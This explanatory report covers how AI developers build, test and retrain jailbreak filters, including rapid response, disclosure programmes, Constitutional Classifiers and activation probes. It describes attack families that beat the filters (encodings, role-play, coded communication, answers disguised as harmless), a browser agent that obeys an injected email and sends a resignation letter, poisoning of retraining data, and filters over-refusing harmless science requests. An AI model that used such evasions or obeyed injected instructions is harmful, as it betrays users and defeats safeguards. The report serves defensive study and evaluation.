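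Retraining took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, but deploying the new filter could take days. The retrained filter also wrongly flagged 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thinks training on more harmless examples from advanced biology would fix this. In a talk listed by SecWest, a security conference organiser, Rajesh Khanna Bolloju describes a loop in which a retrained filter ships only if it still catches enough attacks and keeps false alarms within a set limit.

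### How long an attack keeps working

Anthropic expects that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks (ones that work on most harmful requests in a domain) will be available on at most one day in every five to ten. A simple model shows what this requires. If such jailbreaks appear at random, on average once every $T$ days, and each works for $D$ days before a fix is in service, the share of time with at least one available is

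$$1-e^{-D/T}$$

Suppose one new attack appears each month. To keep the days when an attack still works to one in five, the developer has just under seven days to notice each attack, retrain the filter and deploy it. For one day in ten, it has about three days. Retraining takes less than an hour, so meeting either target depends almost entirely on how quickly the developer notices the attack and deploys the fix.

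RapidResponseBench starts with attacks the developer has already noticed, on the assumption that checks too slow or expensive to run during a conversation can recognise a harmful answer after it is sent. Anthropic looks for attacks using stronger filters that review conversations afterwards, contractors who watch forums and black markets, and rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for people who report universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak that one person finds and keeps private could last much longer than a public one. Anthropic considers this unlikely, since the attacker would have to find it well before everyone else who is looking.

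OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives some evidence that attackers are easy to detect. From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked OpenAI's defences against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tried again. This produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response to some, OpenAI trained its filters further, and in response to others it fixed the product or changed how it bans accounts. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished. That protection is weaker against someone who already has a working jailbreak.

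Even fast detection comes too late if the first successful attack does the harm. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single answer can cause substantial damage. Anthropic bases its case for rapid response on the judgement that a would-be weapon maker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a fix would interrupt the work. It concedes that someone might instead get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without the model.

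Attackers can also target the retraining loop. *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that tampered examples could make the retrained filter block almost all harmless requests on a chosen subject, although a generator trained to resist injected instructions stopped the version of the attack tested.

### A filter retrained under pressure

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, on 9 June 2026, with filters meant to block dangerous requests. Amazon researchers bypassed the filters and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the US government responded to their report with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality.

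Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a retrained filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The figure covers only that technique, so it corresponds to the easier of the two tests in RapidResponseBench. The new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, which included time for government review as well as retraining. Anthropic says the technique exposed only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do. If so, the fix removed little danger while causing extra false alarms for programmers.

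### Looking for the attacks first

With AI agents, the first successful attack often does harm that retraining can't undo. Atlas was OpenAI's web browser, with an agent that could click, type and send email for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across an email containing a prompt injection and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

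OpenAI therefore searches for injections itself, using a language model trained to find them. This in-house attacker can see the agent's private reasoning, which gives it an advantage over outsiders, and it has found strategies that did not appear in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent against these injections, focusing on the ones that still work. It also uses the findings to improve other layers, such as monitoring. By December 2025, every Atlas user had an agent trained this way.

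OpenAI keeps searching for attacks as it updates the agent, so this is closer to the worst-case form of adversarial training than training on a fixed list of attacks. The search still covers only what the in-house attacker can find. OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the update, and no results on kinds of attack left out of training, so outsiders can't tell how much the loop helped. The company doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

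In June 2026 the security company LayerX bypassed the guardrails of Atlas and other AI browsers (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). The next month OpenAI announced that it would close Atlas. It was moving the browsing features into its ChatGPT desktop app and a separate cloud browser (The Next Web, 2026).

### Reporting a jailbreak to its developer

Outside researchers find many of the attacks that a developer would want to train on, but they often have no good way to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks independently. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for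 a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google explains that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave respond that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The evidence on retrained filters supports this claim for variants of a known attack, but Anthropic expects some attacks to need new kinds of defence that take weeks or months to build.

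OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons, but only from people they admit to a programme, who must sign a confidentiality agreement. These agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, so one developer may retrain its filter on an attack that the other never hears about. The developers also grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to play down the severity.

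Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to narrow the confidentiality agreements, publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and share jailbreak data with one another. In the longer run, they propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on the centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would alert every affected company at once, give them a limited time to fix the problem, and publish statistics, including how long each fix took. Outsiders could use those times to check estimates such as Anthropic's one day in five to ten. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems to the existing centre, though developers don't have to act on them.

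OpenAI made its programme for biological jailbreaks ongoing and doubled the top reward to $50,000, but kept the programme private (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). Anthropic opened a channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 that pays nothing but requires no confidentiality agreement. Researchers may report the same jailbreak to other companies and publish it once they have agreed the timing of publication with Anthropic.

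Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other three factors. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline for 19 days would score at or near 0.

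## Constitutional Classifiers: building and measuring filters before and after the model

The filters in Anthropic's retraining test began as a research prototype that learned from written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built the prototype, with one filter on the model's inputs and another on its outputs, and what happened when the company paid outsiders to attack it. The paper also reports how much each filter added, a measurement few developers have published.

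The researchers turned to filters partly because of early experiments in which they trained a model to refuse attacks that had worked. The refusals didn't reliably carry over to other settings, such as from text to code. A separate filter is also easier to update, since the developer can retrain it without changing the main model.

### From written rules to training data

The rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, are plain-language lists of subjects. One list covers forbidden help with weapons, which were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear in the prototype and only chemical in a later version. Another covers what the filter should let through. In the later version, it includes school-level chemistry lessons, unrelated tasks such as writing a film review, and requests that are harmful in other ways, such as for help counterfeiting money. The filter should pass the counterfeiting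 request because it screens only for the forbidden weapons help, and refusing other harmful requests is left to the main model.

Anthropic trained a "helpful-only" model to be helpful but not to avoid harm. This model writes requests for every subject on the lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Even this model sometimes refuses, so another model removes the refusals, which would otherwise be mislabeled in the data.

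This method starts from subjects, whereas WildJailbreak started from attacks that people had used. If the filter misses a subject, the developer can add a line to the rules and generate new examples. In the next stage, augmentation, programs translate or paraphrase the examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, or change the operator's instructions, often combining several of these changes. The changes should preserve the meaning, so each example keeps its label. As in WildJailbreak, the prototype's data included both harmful and harmless disguised examples.

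Anthropic also used automated red teaming, in which a language model received descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and wrote new attacks, including long and multi-turn ones. At first the team kept every attack that produced a harmful answer. Many of these attacks had drifted from the original question, and training on them made the filters block too many harmless requests and become worse at catching jailbreaks. The team then kept an attack only if the answer resembled the helpful-only model's answer to the original question. It balanced these attacks with a nearly equal number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as questions about international law on weapons.

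Together, the automated attacks and their harmless counterparts made up less than 2% of the training examples. They improved the prototype, but Sharma and colleagues left them out of the later version because the harmless counterparts were too close to the forbidden subjects and made it harder for the filter to distinguish harmless text from forbidden text.

### How harmless examples help to catch attacks

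Training on harmless examples also helps the filter catch more attacks, because the developer sets its threshold to keep false alarms below some limit. Suppose the filter gives many ordinary science lessons a score of 0.8. The threshold then has to be above 0.8, and attacks that score below it get through. If training lowers the lessons' scores to 0.3, the developer can lower the threshold and catch more of those attacks without blocking the lessons.

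To measure this, Sharma and colleagues trained filters with and without examples from the permitted list. Both versions were also trained on a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Adding the examples improved robustness by more than 40%, so the general pool could not replace harmless text chosen to mark the boundary. Leaving out any one of the list's three groups, even the unrelated tasks, made the filters worse. WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes helped in a similar way.

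### Stopping an answer partway through

The input filter can read the whole prompt before classifying it. The output filter has to start before the answer is complete, because users expect to see the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output filter predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the prediction passes the threshold.

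For an answer of $T$ tokens, $t_{1:T}$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T})-\sum_{k=1}^{T}\Big[y\log p_k+(1-y)\log(1-p_k)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and $p_k$ is the predicted probability of harm after the first $k$ tokens. The sum penalises wrong predictions at every position. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, weighted by $\lambda$, and it helps preserve the filter's language ability.

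The label applies to the whole answer, so the filter has to predict from the text so far whether the full answer will be harmful. If 30% of the training answers with a certain opening are harmful, the loss is lowest when the filter gives that opening a score of 0.3. The score can then rise or fall as more text arrives.

But the system can't take back a decision to stop, so in use only the highest score matters. Sharma and colleagues build this into the training by defining

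$$p_k=(1-\omega)\,s_k+\omega\max_{j\le k}s_j$$

where $s_k$ is the raw score at token $k$. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, by which point $p_k$ is simply the highest score so far. Suppose a harmless answer gets raw scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With $\omega=0$, the false alarm at the second token counts once, and the three positions add 1.53 to the loss. With $\omega=1$, the 0.7 counts again at the third token, which brings the total to 2.51, and it would count again at every later token. A false alarm near the start of a long answer therefore costs the most, as it should, because the user would lose nearly all of the answer. The training can't start this way because the running maximum passes the learning signal through only one token at a time, which makes it unstable.

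The output filter processes the answer without the prompt, so it may miss harmful content written in a private code. To cover this gap, Sharma and colleagues trained the input filter to block attempts to set up coded communication, whatever the message. The input filter therefore also blocks people who want to play with a harmless cipher.

### Paid attackers against the prototype

Anthropic tested the prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. The filters guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and were built from the same model. About 800 people applied, and the company invited 405. An estimated 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and the filters blocked them at least three times. Participants received a description of the design and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the system to answer ten forbidden questions.

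A language model graded each answer by counting how many details it shared with typical helpful-only answers. An answer passed if its count was at least half the helpful-only average. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

Participants submitted 113 reports, of which Sharma and colleagues excluded 28, mostly because they were invalid or off topic. No report passed on all ten questions, so by the study's definition nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Nine reports passed on more than six questions. When answers had to be as detailed as a helpful-only model's to pass, no single report passed on more than five questions, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. Results also depended a good deal on the question, with only four reports passing on the hardest and more than 30 on the easiest.

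Sharma and colleagues estimate from activity logs and participants' reports that this work took 4,720 hours, with a range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. The "over 3,000 hours" in their summary is a cautious figure based on the low end of that range.

The grading probably made some jailbreaks look more harmful than they were. Many of the best reports reworded the question more generally or drew out very long answers, and the resulting answers earned points for technical vocabulary without giving usable instructions. Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants mostly exploited the grader, which was weaker than the filters. On the other hand, participants were paid once an answer reached half the usual detail, so they had little reason to try to extract more.

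A larger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, which is far too much for a commercial product. The high refusal rate also weakens the evidence that the prototype resists jailbreaks, because a jailbreak gets past a filter by looking like ordinary text, and this filter blocked a lot of ordinary text.

### What partial answers are worth

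Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a complicated project needs many correct answers in a row. They illustrate this with a simple model in which a project has $N$ steps and fails if any step fails. A person completes a step 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. They assume, from the best participant's results, that an attacker gets a full answer to 60% of questions and a half-detailed one to the rest. The chances of finishing the project without and with the filters are then

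$$0.95^N \quad\text{and}\quad (0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5)^N=0.77^N$$

For 50 steps, the filters cut the chance from 7.7% to about 0.0002%, a factor of about 36,000. (Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction by a factor of about 100,000.) For five steps, the filters cut it only from 77% to 27%.

The benefit therefore depends heavily on how long the project is and on the assumption that a bad answer ruins it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that in practice people can notice a mistake and ask again. A person who kept asking until each step worked would gain far more from a partial jailbreak than that assumption implies. So the absence of a universal jailbreak is most reassuring for long projects in which errors are hard to detect.

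### A fault outside the filters

One report at first seemed to pass on all ten questions. The output filter had flagged the harmful answers, but a fault in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the flag. Sharma and colleagues don't count the report as a universal jailbreak, because the filters hadn't failed. Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 counts jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities, so by that standard the headline result has an exception.

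Testing the filter alone would have missed this fault, because a developer would have run the filter on saved answers, counted the flags, and recorded all of these answers as catches. Finding the fault required attacking the complete system and looking at what reached the user.

Even when the software stops an answer as soon as it is flagged, the user sees everything the model wrote before the flag. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to attacks on a later version of the filters. The system blocked 96.7% of them. For the attacks that only the output filter caught, they cut each answer at the flag and had a language model judge the text before it. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attacks, the user would already have received harmful information. The filters never blocked another 3.3%, so a developer who counts only flags would underestimate the leakage by about a quarter.

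### Success rates layer by layer

Sharma and colleagues sent a random tenth of the bug bounty prompts to four versions of the system to see what each layer contributed. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer.

| Defences in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
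| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

The way the prompts were produced casts doubt on two easy conclusions, that safety training does almost nothing and that the input filter provides nearly all the protection.

The figure was only 16% even though the helpful-only model was not trained to refuse. Sharma and colleagues think the participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filters, so that even a model that doesn't refuse no longer gave the forbidden information. At least 84% of the sample could not have shown a failure of any defence, because those prompts didn't work even without one.

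The figure for safety training has a similar problem. The participants were attacking a model that already had this training, along with filters on its input and output, so they had no reason to send the blunt requests that safety training stops best. A request mild enough to pass the input filter is also less likely to make the model refuse, as Karne found with Gemma. The drop from 16% to 14% therefore shows how little safety training added against people who were already working around it. It would probably have stopped a much larger share of ordinary harmful requests.

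The figures for the filters have a different weakness, which is that only the complete system faced people who were trying to beat it. The other three versions had only a static test. An attacker facing the input filter alone could have written prompts that disguised the question more and the answer less. Such prompts might have succeeded against the input filter well over 2% of the time, which would make the output filter's contribution look larger.

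The input filter's row came first, so that filter got the credit for every attack that each filter could have stopped on its own. Sharma and colleagues give no result for the output filter alone, so readers can't work out how much the two filters' misses overlap, or how the combined result compares with what independent filters would achieve.

A fairer comparison leaves out the prompts that don't work on an undefended model. Judging by the table, about 3% of the working prompts still succeeded against both filters (0.5% out of 16%). In a later, similar test, Anthropic kept only bug-bounty attacks whose answers had at least half the usual detail. The earlier filters blocked 93.1% of these, which is still a high rate, but about one in 14 got through, compared with one in 200 of all the prompts in the original sample.

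### Techniques left out of training

The improved filters are smaller than the prototype's. Sharma and colleagues built them from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with more training data, more kinds of augmentation and a longer list of permitted subjects. When they trained these filters on the prototype's rules, the attack success rate on the bug-bounty sample fell below 0.5%, and the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic fell from 44% to about 1.74%. Much of the prototype's over-refusal was evidently unnecessary for blocking these attacks. But none of the participants had attacked the new filters, so their advantage may not hold against attackers who adapt to them.

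For the main automated tests, the team guarded a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with filters trained on the narrower rules about chemical weapons. They wrote attacks on ten forbidden questions by combining published jailbreak techniques, attacks from their own red teaming, and text transformations such as translation. They then removed the attacks that didn't get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

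With this check, Claude's safety training alone let through 86% of the attacks, compared with 14% of the bug-bounty prompts. The rate was higher because the new set contained only attacks that worked on a willing model, while most of the bug-bounty prompts didn't.

With both filters in place, the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, and no single transformation got answers to all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a filter, giving it written instructions with or without 32 worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. The trained filters came from a smaller model, but they caught more attacks than any of these setups and added fewer refusals and less computation.

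Some of the attacks used transformations that also appeared in the training data, so the team set apart 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from it. Some of these were new jailbreaks, and some came from people trying to get round filters of this kind. *WildTeaming at Scale* reported no such test, so this is stronger evidence that training on collected and generated attacks can help against unfamiliar ones. Sharma and colleagues describe the fall from 86% to under 5% as a result on held-out attacks, but Anthropic's web page about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the same figures for a set of 10,000 generated prompts. It therefore isn't clear that the figures come from the 5,681 attempts alone.

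The held-out attacks are also a weaker test of generalisation for the output filter, because it sees only the answer, and a new way of asking a question may still produce a familiar kind of answer. The output filter did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the held-out set had more jailbreaks that damaged the model's answers, and that damaged answers looked more suspicious. Blocking a held-out attack could therefore mean that the input filter had generalised to a new technique, or that the output filter had recognised an answer much like those in its training data. The difference hardly matters to a user of the whole system, but it does matter for predicting what happens when an attacker finds a technique that also changes how the answer looks.

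The filters caught more attacks at the same false-alarm rate when they were trained on more data, and generally when that data included more kinds of augmentation. Larger filters also did better, and larger input filters had a smaller gap in performance between familiar and held-out attacks. These trends are consistent with the filters having learned something beyond their training examples. However, all the tests were static and used the same ten questions, so the 5,681 attempts amount to far fewer independent cases.

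### Which data set the thresholds

A test on held-out attacks is less informative if the developer also uses those attacks to tune the filter. Sharma and colleagues tried different pairs of thresholds for the two filters and chose the pair that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak set, apparently including the held-out part. The pair also had to keep false alarms on harmless data within set limits. On WildChat, the filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false alarms in conversations with several turns, and the total false-alarm rate on single messages could not exceed 5%. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound risky, the filters could add at most 5 points.

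This probably didn't distort the result much. Lowering either threshold can only catch more attacks, so the limits on false alarms largely determine how low the thresholds go. The jailbreak set mostly affects how the permitted false alarms are divided between the two filters. Fitting two thresholds to thousands of attacks leaves little room for overfitting, although choosing them on separate attacks would have been cleaner.

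Changes made in response to test results could matter more. Sharma and colleagues advise developers to use evaluation sets like this one to guide repeated improvements, and to update the rules when a test exposes a weakness. Each such change carries some information from the test into the filter, even if no test prompt enters the training data.

### What the improved filters cost

In a random sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant, but the true increase could still be about that large. For a service with a million conversations a day, that would mean 3,800 more refusals daily.

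Among harmless WildChat conversations about chemistry, the model refused 3.6% and the filters blocked another 3.4%. The filters wrongly flagged 26% of questions on a graduate-level chemistry benchmark, compared with 1.5% on an easier one, so people who work in the field are the most likely to be wrongly flagged. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, and Sharma and colleagues therefore expect the mistakes to become less common as models improve.

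The filters added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of computation. Most of this came from reading prompts, because the average prompt in the traffic sample was about 19,300 tokens long, more than 30 times the length of the average answer. The estimate uses list prices and assumes efficient reuse of earlier computation, so a real service might pay a different amount.

### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind these filters. Participants had to get the model to answer eight forbidden questions in order. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Another participant's jailbreak came close, but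 it needed substantial changes for some questions and, for the last one, parts of the answer in the prompt. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

The successful attacks used encodings, role-play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt-injection-style instructions, all of which were well known. The training rules had explicitly covered some of these families, so a filter trained against a family of attacks can still miss a new attack from it.

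The low rate of four winners out of 339 needs careful interpretation. According to Anthropic's safeguards report, the 339 had already got past the filters on the first question, so more people may have tried. They spent about 11 hours each on average. The four winners each needed at least 33 hours, with a mean of 50, so most participants stopped well short of the time any winner needed. Anthropic also offered no prize until the third day. More people might have succeeded with more time or an earlier prize.

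The challenge was in some ways easier for attackers than real use. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, and those who got past the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of feedback on it. A real attacker would instead have to test the answers in practice. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, so participants did not face rapid response.

The winning jailbreaks reduced the model's ability somewhat. Across the eight questions, the jailbroken answers that passed had about 70% as many of the expected details as helpful-only answers, though on one question they had slightly more. This is weak evidence of how much a determined attacker could get, because participants moved on as soon as they passed a question.

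The challenge software had faults that did not involve the filters. VentureBeat reported an interface bug that let people advance through levels without jailbreaking the model. The grader also refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic found that 0.26% would have had a different outcome if it had worked properly. Anyone who counted cleared levels without checking the answers would have misjudged the filters.

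The prototype withstood attacks for two months and the challenge version for five days. But the prototype refused far more ordinary requests and its attackers got much less feedback, so the two results can't show how much robustness Anthropic gave up to make the filters usable.

In May 2025, Anthropic deployed filters of this kind with Claude Opus 4. They were smaller than those in the challenge and had to raise fewer false alarms, so Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. Before release, they blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts generated with known jailbreak transformations and 98.3% of the working attacks that people had devised against an earlier version in the bug bounty. They missed 1.7% of the bug-bounty attacks, nearly six times the 0.3% they missed of the generated prompts. If Anthropic had used any of the bug-bounty attacks in training, the true gap would be wider.

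These filters still judged the prompt and the answer separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this by making an answer look harmless when read without the prompt.

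## Rebuilt filters and activation probes at Anthropic and Google

The attacks that got past Anthropic's separate input and output filters tend to make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on a graduate-level science benchmark fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. This difference concerned the researchers because it suggests that an attacker could find another attack that weakens the model less.

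Anthropic changed the filters in three ways and paid outsiders to attack each new version. Also in January 2026, Google DeepMind published a study of activation probes that detect requests for help with hacking. Google's study had no paid attackers, but it tested more of the ways real prompts can differ from training data.

### One filter for the whole exchange

The first change replaced the input and output filters with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then judges each new batch of tokens together with everything before it as the model writes. This used about 50% more compute than the old pair of filters because the old output filter was a smaller model.

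Cunningham and colleagues made the exchange classifier by giving their usual input classifier, built from Claude Haiku 3.5, the answer as well as the input. They didn't train it specially for this task, so any improvement came mainly from the additional text. They set the thresholds of both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so the exchange classifier couldn't look better just by blocking more.

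The paid attackers had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The old pair of filters had 13 serious failures in 695,000 prompts. Four of those attacks worked on all eight questions and reportedly took an average of 27 hours to find. The exchange classifier had two serious failures in 226,000 prompts. One worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours to find.

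### A first stage that only escalates

The next version runs a small classifier on all traffic and passes whatever it flags, about 10%, to a stronger one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without affecting users, because the system refuses a request only if both classifiers flag it.

Both classifiers also have to flag an attack before the system blocks it:

$$P(\text{blocked})=P(\text{first flags})\times P(\text{second flags}\mid\text{first flags})$$

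If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second catches 98% of those, the system blocks about 93%. Even a perfect second stage can't stop an attack that the first stage misses. By contrast, when either of two filters can block a request on its own, adding the second can only raise the catch rate.

Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's own red-teaming data. The system's performance on a new kind of attack therefore depends partly on whether a small model scores it above a threshold chosen on known attacks. Flagging an attack as slightly suspicious is easier than deciding whether to block it, but the small model must still generalise to new kinds of attack, and testing it on known ones can't show whether it does.

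The two-stage version needed less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's computation. Much of the saving came from newer models and better engineering, since even running the new second-stage classifier on everything would have cut the computation to a third.

Paid attackers found five serious failures in 569,000 prompts, and none of their attacks got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so the bounty results alone would have made this version seem safer than it was.

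### What an activation probe computes

The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the two-stage system's computation, because it read all the traffic. An activation probe needs far less, since it reuses numbers the guarded model has already computed. An earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that simple probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size.

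The newer probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$z_t=W^\top\psi_t+b,\qquad p_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$ from every layer of the network, and $W$ and $b$ are learned. The score $z_t$ can be any number, and the second formula turns it into a probability of harm, $p_t$. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, this calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

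A single word can produce a high score by accident, so during training Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores over the last $M=16$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}$$

Suppose one token in a harmless answer scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2. Without averaging, that token would give a probability of harm above 99.9%. Averaging the 16 scores gives about −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of 20%. Sixteen tokens in a row that each score 2 would still give 88%, so averaging preserves a sustained signal. In use, the system replaces the 16-token window with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

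They also changed the loss, because ordinary training gives an intermediate score to an opening that harmful and harmless answers share. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

with $\tau=1$, so the tokens with the highest scores count most. Take a harmful exchange with just two positions, a harmless opening that scores −3 and a harmful continuation that scores 3. The opening gets about 0.25% of the weight, so the probe can call it harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, a score of 3 at one of the positions would get nearly all the weight and a large penalty. That is appropriate for a filter that stops the answer at the first flag. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the attack success rate, and the two together worked best. They also did better than the running maximum that Anthropic had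 used to train its first output filter.

### Combining a probe with a text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues compared the filters on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work had never gone into the training data. Splitting the data by person is stricter than splitting it at random, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other, though different people may still use the same techniques.

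At the same false-alarm rate on WildChat, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly as few as the classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and fewer than the small first-stage classifier. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, so its false-alarm rate on WildChat probably understates how often it would do so for people who work in those fields.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked substantially better than using either alone. Combining the Haiku classifier with the small text classifier helped much less, though it takes more compute to run. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the small text classifier's did. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the probe seems to add more because it reads activations instead of text.

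Several features of this test probably make the combination look better than it is. Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixing weights on the test data, although equal weights did almost as well. They counted an attack as stopped if the filter raised a flag at any point, even if harmful text had already reached the user. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, from attackers who had presumably been trying to beat text filters. An attacker who faced a probe might have found different weaknesses.

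In the final system, the probe reads everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The decision then depends on both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The rebuilt filters cost about a fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that they would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

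Over an estimated 1,736 hours, paid attackers sent the final system about 198,000 prompts and found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

### How much the failure counts can show

The table gives the results for all four versions. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that treat serious failures as rare, independent events.

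| Version | Guarded model | Serious failures | Prompts | Failures per million prompts (range) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 (1.1–32.0) | 0.038% |
| Two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) | 0.036% |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) | 0.050% |

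The failure rate falls by more than half with the exchange classifier, but two failures are very few to base this on. If the exchange classifier were exactly as easy to beat as the old filters, each of the 15 failures would have had a 24.5% chance of being one of its failures, since it received 24.5% of the prompts. The probability that it would have two or fewer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}(0.245)^k(0.755)^{15-k}\approx 0.25$$

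So a result at least this favourable would occur by luck about a quarter of the time. The same calculation gives 11% for the two-stage version and 15% for the final system. Together, the three rebuilt versions had eight failures in 993,000 prompts, and a difference that large would occur by luck only about 4% or 5% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that rebuilding the filters helped, but we can't tell from the counts which new version is best. If some participants reported several variants of one idea, the uncertainty is larger than calculated here.

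The guarded models also changed between campaigns, though Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because the filters largely determine how robust the system is. For the last two versions, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones. The samples should have made attackers more effective, which would make the later results more impressive. But participants also no longer had to spend credits on prompts. If this led them to send more prompts per idea, the failure rate per prompt would fall even if the filters were no stronger.

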